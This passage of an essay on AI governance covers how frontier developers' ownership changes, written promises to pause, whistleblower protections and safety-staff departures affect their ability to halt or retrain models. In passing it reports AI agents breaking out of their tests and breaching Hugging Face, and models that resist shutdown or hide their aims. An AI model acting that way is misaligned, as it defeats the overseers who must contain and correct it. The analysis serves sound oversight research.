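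DeepMind had little bargaining power because it needed Google's money. In 2019 alone, its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. DeepMind also lost a source of outside scrutiny when Google absorbed its health-care business. DeepMind had appointed a panel of independent reviewers for that business in 2016, and disbanded it after announcing the transfer in 2018. The panel dealt with matters such as the use of patients' records, so disbanding it did not directly affect anyone's ability to stop a frontier model. But the panel had published reports criticizing the company, which an internal committee is much less likely to do.

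DeepMind continued its safety research under Google. In 2023, Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the combined laboratory published a safety framework in 2024. Nobody can tell from the public record whether an independent DeepMind would have held back any model that Google released.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its roughly 70 employees without buying the company. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but most of the people who had built its models now worked for an ordinary company. Microsoft had made a similar offer to hire OpenAI's staff four months earlier.

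Inflection's written safety commitments remained in place after the deal. It had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and it signed another set at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left. It also kept its chatbot, Pi, running, but there is no public account of how many safety specialists remained or whether they could have retrained Pi's model if a serious fault had appeared.

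The employees who left joined a company with far more money for safety work, so the deal may have made the models they built later safer. No regulator seems to have examined whether it did. Britain's competition authority treated the hiring as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, but its review was about competition rather than safety.

The changes of ownership at xAI differed from the others because Musk kept the final say over its chatbot, Grok, throughout. xAI merged with his social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in February 2026. The merger gave xAI direct control of the platform where many people used Grok. When Grok posted antisemitic messages there in July 2025, xAI deleted posts and temporarily restricted the chatbot's replies. Owning X made that easier, but Grok's close link to the platform had also exposed a large audience to the messages.

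Some of xAI's safety promises had weakened before either merger. It had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024. In February 2025, it published a draft safety framework and said it would finish it within three months, but it took until August. The merger with X happened within those three months, and nothing public shows whether it contributed to the delay. After the SpaceX deal, former employees told The Verge that safety had become a very low priority at xAI. They blamed Musk's views, which were not new. It is unclear whether anyone at SpaceX could overrule him about releasing Grok, or whether SpaceX's directors took on any responsibility for xAI's framework.

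### Could a richer owner make a pause easier?

A new owner could also make a pause more affordable. In the worked example, the heavily committed company runs out of cash after three months, but a parent group with large profits elsewhere could fund the pause for years. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earns most of its money from advertising. SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and xAI's deals with Anthropic bring in money that does not depend on Grok. A start-up with a single product has no other business to fund a pause.

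Large companies have withdrawn AI products, including Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and took about six months to start restoring the feature. A company that urgently needed the revenue might have brought it back sooner. But none of these products earned much, so they are weak evidence of whether a rich owner would withdraw its main product. Rich owners also take on new costs. Axios reported in June 2026 that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

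Investors have their own reasons to want a pause. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported. The company, and therefore its shareholders, would bear any uninsured losses. Smaller failures could also be expensive, because business customers who stop trusting a model can leave almost immediately. An investor who expects to hold shares for ten years might accept the loss of a month's revenue to avoid either outcome.

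This argument works well for harm that a company would survive, but less well for a catastrophe, because shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion, and other people would bear the rest. Shareholders may therefore accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

Pension funds and other investors who own a small part of almost every large company are a partial exception. They have a stronger financial reason to favour caution because a catastrophe would damage their other holdings too. But they would struggle to impose it at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the general votes. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for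 a year.

A listing may at least give such investors better information. Gadinis expects public AI companies to reveal more about their work, partly because the law requires it and partly because they want investors to trust them. This would help investors judge a company's general approach to safety. In an emergency, though, they might first learn of a fault when the company announced a pause, and some would sell at once. Executives who foresee that reaction have a reason to wait for more evidence before pausing.

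## Written promises to pause and who can change them

A developer can guard against the temptation to wait for more evidence by writing down in advance what evidence will make it stop. Leading developers do this in their published safety frameworks. The weakness is that a company can usually rewrite its own rules.

### From a test result to a duty to stop

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks show how a framework should work. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

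Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint, reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper tests, such as trials by human experts. It then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group. If a model is Critical and the safeguards are missing, the rule is to "halt further development".

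A test result can lead to a pause only after people have judged what it means, whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to accept the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had similar trouble with its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. In unclear cases, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

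### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's return. The framework rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and only models that scored "high" or below "can be developed further". OpenAI described pausing as a "last resort" that might be necessary, and recommended safety drills at least once a year. The company's leaders made decisions under the framework, including whether to amend it, and the board could overrule them.

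The April 2025 version kept the halt but changed the condition for ending it. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI had to bring the risk back down to "high" before it resumed work on a model's capabilities. Under the 2025 version, the halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the document requires safeguards that actually minimise the risk during development, but a company in a hurry could rely on the weaker wording. OpenAI also shifted priority from the safety drills to continuously testing its safeguards against simulated attacks.

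The new version also changed which capabilities would trigger a halt:

| Capability | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help | Critical if the model can do it across "all software projects" | Critical if it can do it in many well-defended systems |
| Surviving and copying itself with little or no human help | Critical | Under study, with no halt attached |
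| Doing AI research | Critical if fully autonomous | Critical if it surpasses human researchers, or makes progress five times faster for several months |
| Persuading almost anyone to act against their own interests | Critical | Outside the framework |

Some of these changes made a halt more likely. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, in terms that closely match the 2025 wording on software flaws. Astra might not have met the 2023 test for software flaws, although the 2023 and 2025 versions both include a second test, based on planning and carrying out new kinds of attack.

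For self-copying, by contrast, OpenAI removed an automatic halt. Its reason was that it did not yet understand this danger well enough to set a firm threshold. But its definition of the capability includes resisting shutdown, so the halt no longer applies to the models that would be hardest to correct.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI argued that a rival's release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and so limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

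The published framework does not name who approved these changes, but OpenAI's usual procedure gave the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. OpenAI said it needed a framework suited to more capable models and more frequent releases. A critic quoted in Fortune (2025) wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was happy overall to see an update that "wasn't strictly required". Others objected to dropping persuasion from the framework. OpenAI replied that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

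In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical, but it announced a rewrite only on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached that level. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covers the whole of training. Most of the existing document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

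OpenAI was therefore revising its rule on halting development just as the rule first applied to one of its models. It announced stricter measures with the rewrite, such as closer monitoring during training, but these did not settle whether the promise to halt would remain. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, cautioned that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

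### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The original promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstrips its safety procedures. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

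Anthropic had already made smaller changes. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers at that level did not depend on theft.

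In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, politicians had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not yet possible. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

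Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise to pause because it expected the problem, before any pause had tested the argument.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together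 and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely case. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, but the current wording, that it "would strongly consider" doing so, commits it to very little.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says its governance rules are similar to those in the previous version, so the board presumably approved the February rewrite. The trustees cannot veto an amendment. However, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models are already dangerous, the Trust and the board must both approve its risk report. The board could remove this requirement after consulting the trustees.

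According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company had revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July revision, steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic still declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build, although it did not think its newest released model had reached it.

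Meeting the threshold did not automatically require a pause, but less than three weeks later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can pause without having made a binding promise, but it can then decide for itself when to resume.

### How researchers grade these promises

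Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in their 2025 study against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The researchers think a framework should commit a company to pausing if it cannot put the required safeguards in place. They treat this as part of risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17%. A company that copied every best practice would score only 39% in that area, the lowest such figure among the four areas they graded. Several companies also measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, while Anthropic scored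 75%.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and scoring involves judgement. Anthropic also earned its top score before it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would hardly deter it, though a public finding that it had broken the law might deter it more.

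The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

Neither law necessarily covers the promises to pause. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. In it, the company promises not to release a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. The document does not include the promise to "halt further development", which remains in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with California's act. A regulator could argue that OpenAI's two frameworks belong together, since the company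 says that both describe its practices, but a fine for breaking or deleting the promise to halt is uncertain.

The laws make some amendments easier to see. OpenAI says it will publish material changes to its legal framework, with reasons, within 30 days. It will also present them to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary for oversight. This partly answers the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that companies weaken commitments without explanation. But new leaders could change a rule and release a model well before the 30 days were up.

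### When a company should be free to amend its promises

The record partly supports the view that rules written in 2023 had to change because nobody then knew how to test for these dangers or what the safeguards would cost. OpenAI's original threshold for software flaws was almost impossibly high, and Anthropic's original schedule made its tests worse. A promise that a company cannot keep also misleads the people who rely on it. Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, which would have been worse than admitting the problem.

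Anthropic now also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal of having an automated way to find weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse almost three months early. The company also plans to address the wider problem of competition by proposing policies on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

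The opposing view is that a promise gives no protection in a crisis if its maker can withdraw it under pressure. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to amend it. Competition was also not new, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023.

The first view justifies changing tests and thresholds much better than it justifies removing the duty to pause. Learning to measure a danger better doesn't give a company a reason to carry on once it has found that danger. Anthropic's case for removing the duty depends on a prediction that competitors would not stop. That prediction has some support. In August 2026, a week after OpenAI said it was slowing some of its work, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But a company that expects others to carry on should consider allowing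 narrow exceptions, as OpenAI did in 2025, before it drops the promise.

### Whether new leaders or owners caused the changes

No public evidence links any of these amendments to a change of leadership or ownership. Altman and Dario Amodei ran their companies throughout. OpenAI's 2025 revision came while it was trying to restructure, and its 2026 rewrite came a few weeks after it reorganised its safety teams. Anthropic dropped its promise nine months before its shares began trading. Investors' expectations may have influenced these decisions, but the companies cited competition, weak regulation and new evidence about their models.

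A developer can therefore drop a promise to pause without a governance crisis. A crisis would increase the danger by letting people who never made the promise amend it. A new chief executive of OpenAI could rewrite the Preparedness Framework, though the board could reverse the decision. At Anthropic, a new chief executive would need the board's approval first, and the company has promised to publish any new version of its own policy by the day it takes effect. Staff who opposed the change would then have a chance to object before anyone relied on it.

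## Departures and dismissals of safety staff

Staff can object to a weaker safety rule only if they still work at the company and feel able to speak. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI closed or reorganised several of its safety teams, many of its safety researchers left, and it dismissed others. An Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI developers were gambling with people's lives. How much such losses reduce a developer's ability to pause, roll back or retrain a model depends on what the people who left had contributed, though critics often treat them as proof that the developer can no longer keep its models safe.

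When safety staff leave or are dismissed, a developer can lose the skill needed to find and repair faults. It can also lose people with standing, meaning those whose rank, reputation or formal role obliges managers to answer their objections. The remaining staff may lose candour and become less willing to report bad news. These losses do not always occur together. A company might replace a specialist within months and still have nobody senior who would argue for a stop. Dismissing one junior employee might remove very little skill but make hundreds of colleagues more careful about what they report.

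Months before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange, and twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives repeated the account in a letter to Altman, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. If the account is accurate, OpenAI employees saw the problem and reported it but lacked the standing to get anyone to act.

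### OpenAI's safety teams from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, six months after Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *OpenAI exodus*, a commentary on the departures, recounts Leike's complaint that the company had given the team too few resources and broken its promise on computing power. If Leike was right, the team had little influence even before its leaders left. Managers who withhold promised computing power from a safety team in normal times may also withhold what it needs for an expensive repair, such as retraining a model.

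Many of their colleagues left too, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April 2024, estimated in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety is the study of how to keep such systems from causing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the departures: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

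Kokotajlo connected these losses to the crisis of November 2023. He had begun to worry about OpenAI's culture before then, but said that the removal of three directors who cared about AGI safety "sealed the deal". He could not speak for everyone who had resigned, but his account suggests that a governance crisis can keep driving people away for months after the company seems to have recovered.

Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers devised some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models, such as methods to stop them from writing malware. The researchers OpenAI lost could therefore have helped to repair ordinary faults, even if AGI itself is a distant problem. Some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, think that it is and that fears about it are overblown.

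In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage had advised the company's leaders on how well prepared they were for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that he wanted more freedom to publish. The team mostly advised, so closing it probably hurt OpenAI's credibility more than its ability to repair a model. The other members moved to different teams, and some of the projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment.

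OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026, when the company merged its safety and research teams. He had been there since 2021, and his work covered the tests for dangerous capabilities and the reward systems used to train models. Few people would have known more about how to find a fault in a model and what to change in the next training run. His interim replacement, Saachi Jain, was the third person to hold the job in about two years.

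The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Engadget apologised for repeating the report in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which states that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Both sides agree that separate senior researchers now handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI says they all report to Jain.

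It matters more that someone has time to consider the dangers together than that these people still form a team. A model that is only moderately good at both hacking and AI research could be more dangerous than a specialist in either field would conclude alone. Jain could presumably notice this, but she also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work. Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February, so he led the team for only about five months. Two earlier heads, Aleksander Mądry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also moved to other work inside OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) found no sign that anyone lost a job in the 2026 change, so OpenAI kept their expertise even if the role lost some standing.

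### Anthropic and other developers

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe Coxon as a pretraining researcher, meaning he worked on the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Because he was not on a safety team, a count of departing safety staff would leave him out, although a company that had to retrain a base model would need his kind of skill. Anthropic has many other pretraining researchers, so losing one is unlikely to have made much difference.

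Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He meant a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That a senior employee could publicly contradict the company's hopes and keep his job is good evidence of candour at Anthropic, though a junior employee might not feel as safe.

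In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a similar, recurring pattern at older technology companies. A company sets up a team to study the harm its products might do, and at first gives its work priority. Executives gradually lose interest and cut the team's funding, and some of its members speak out. The company then disbands the team in a reorganisation and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer's examples are Frances Haugen, who left Meta and became a whistleblower, and Google's AI ethics team, after Google dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru. Neither case involved a model that somebody needed to stop, so they are better evidence of how companies treat critics than of whether the companies could still repair their products.

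Inflection is the clearest case of a company that may have lost the skill to retrain its model, because most of its staff went to Microsoft in 2024. Most of the people who train models at OpenAI and Anthropic stayed.

### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than all their other pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and the news site Vox reported the terms. OpenAI then dropped the terms and told most former employees that it would not enforce their promises. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers the aftermath.

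The old terms make the record before May 2024 hard to interpret, because former employees who said nothing may have been content or protecting their shares. Some of the apparent rise in safety resignations since then could be because people are now free to explain why they left.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other developers published an open letter on the subject, called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported that they wanted staff to be able to raise concerns both inside their companies and in public. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed the letter in full. It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

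1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks.
2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

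The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reflects the signatories' main legal argument, which is that most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime, but a developer can usually train a dangerous model without breaking any law. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An employee who judged this badly could give valuable information to a competitor or a hostile government.

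In July 2024, Senator Schatz's office published a letter in which five senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practice itself.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in spring 2024. By his own account, the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a safety document with outside researchers, after removing what he thought was sensitive. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a February press release from the campaign group, drew attention to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. In both cases a warning came before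 the dismissal, but that would also be true if OpenAI had dismissed a frequent critic for an unrelated reason.

### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit AI evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

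OpenAI said publicly that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told NPR that each of them had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

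*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) compares the accounts the researchers gave on social media. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for recruiting and had later asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department had not done so. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

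On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. They denied leaking concerns to The Information, which had published an article about whether staff could still monitor Astra. They urged OpenAI to keep its models open to close monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues "afraid to speak". The day before, an OpenAI research leader had told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and did "not terminate employees for raising concerns".

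The public evidence is not enough to decide who is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence for its accusations, and all three researchers have an interest in rejecting them. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke rules that OpenAI would have overlooked in other employees. Testing this would require knowing how OpenAI treats staff outside the safety teams who do the same things.

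House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked for some of this information in a letter of 29 October. In 11 sets of questions, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter also says that OpenAI reportedly built its case by checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and their use alone does not show what anyone sent. Casar's group asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. The letter has no legal force, so OpenAI could refuse.

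Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost some expertise. Korbak and Balesni had studied in detail how OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests, and Balesni had also worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. Someone who reads their notes will probably still be slower than they were to recognise the same behaviour in a different form.

The effect on candour depends less on whether OpenAI was justified than on whether its remaining staff believe it was. If the company has good evidence but keeps it private, an employee who hears only that a colleague talked to METR and then lost his job may say less to METR. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons not to publish details about individuals. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had a similar problem.

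Two examples suggest that fear had not silenced everyone, but neither shows whether an employee who wants to stay would now report a problem alone. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The letter used the term "pacing", which Wang had coined. The employees signed in large numbers and before the dismissals. David Robinson published his criticism of OpenAI's hurried launches two days after the news of the dismissals broke, but he was resigning and no longer had a job there to lose.

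### What California law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

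Safety staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. A developer may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them each month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors at least every three months.

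The act does not cover reports to journalists or private organisations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably should not be one. He had no firm view on whether OpenAI had treated the three fairly (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Based on what is publicly known, the three would probably not count as whistleblowers in law.

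A company needs to control who describes its security systems to outsiders. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the disputed information was about how OpenAI had built its infrastructure, which an attacker could use. But developers now invite in outside evaluators, who learn a great deal from informal conversations with staff. An employee who can be fired for saying slightly too much, under rules that only the company interprets, will probably keep to prepared answers. The developer could reduce this problem without a new law by writing down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and letting staff ask for a ruling when unsure.

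The act also gives little protection to employees with weak evidence. An employee who thinks a model is hiding its aims may have only a few odd results, which might not amount to a "specific and substantial" danger. The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off in 2025 would not have qualified. Yet early, uncertain warnings are often the most useful, because problems are still easy to correct.

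Its rule on anonymous reports could still help directors judge whether staff are speaking openly. If the number of reports fell sharply after October 2026 while the number of incidents stayed the same, directors would have good reason to suspect that staff had become afraid to report problems. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because companies do not have to publish the figures.

### How unusual were the losses?

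Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left in roughly the first eight months of 2024. His is the only figure in this record that includes the size of the group. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the rest of OpenAI's staff, but at an assumed turnover of 20% a year, about 4 people in a group of 30 would leave in eight months. Even at 40% a year, which would be very high, only about 9 would leave. Unless Kokotajlo's count was badly wrong, AGI safety staff were leaving unusually fast.

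The figure was a rough estimate by a critic who had already resigned, and he decided who counted as working on AGI safety. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but gave no figure of its own. The estimate also counts only those who remained from an original group and excludes any new hires. OpenAI as a whole more than doubled in size in the year after November 2023.

The record after August 2024 consists mainly of team closures and the departures of well-known people. Adding these up is misleading because the same people and projects can appear more than once. For example, some of AGI Readiness's work went to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI later closed too, so the same work could be counted as two losses. Journalists also report when a head of safety leaves, but very rarely when an engineer joins.

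Leaders outside safety also left OpenAI in 2026. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left by mid-August, and three senior product and engineering staff left on a single day in April. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, stepped down because of illness. Brad Lightcap, a long-serving executive, left to start something new. High turnover across the company weakens the theory that OpenAI was driving out safety staff in particular. Losing those staff can still do harm, because a company that keeps losing managers also loses the people who remember why a safeguard exists.

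### Do safety staff gain influence inside research teams?

In a memo to staff, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the July 2026 merger, writing that it would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research department has less independence, and less power to delay a product, than one that reports separately.

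The GPT-4o episode supports both arguments. A safety researcher working alongside the people who added the new reward signal might have asked how it would affect the main signal. Safety staff who see only the finished model cannot influence such choices. But the last chance to prevent harm came just before release, when managers overruled the testers. At that stage, a safety team needs someone who can delay a launch without damaging their career, which is harder when their manager is also responsible for finishing the model.

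The warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach complicate the critics' case, because OpenAI's safety teams still reported separately at the time and executives apparently ignored the warnings anyway. The Next Web adds, in OpenAI's favour, that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Reporting separately gives safety staff standing only if senior people have to respond to them.

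OpenAI's slowdown in August, a few weeks after the merger, is weak evidence that the merged teams could still bring about a stop, because it followed a public breach. A better test would be a case where the safety staff wanted to delay a model, the researchers did not, and no outsider knew about the problem, but no such case is public. For now, the merger seems most likely to make faults easier to prevent and repair but to weaken late objections. Because the Safety and Security Committee is outside the merged teams, it could compensate for this if staff tell it about their disagreements.

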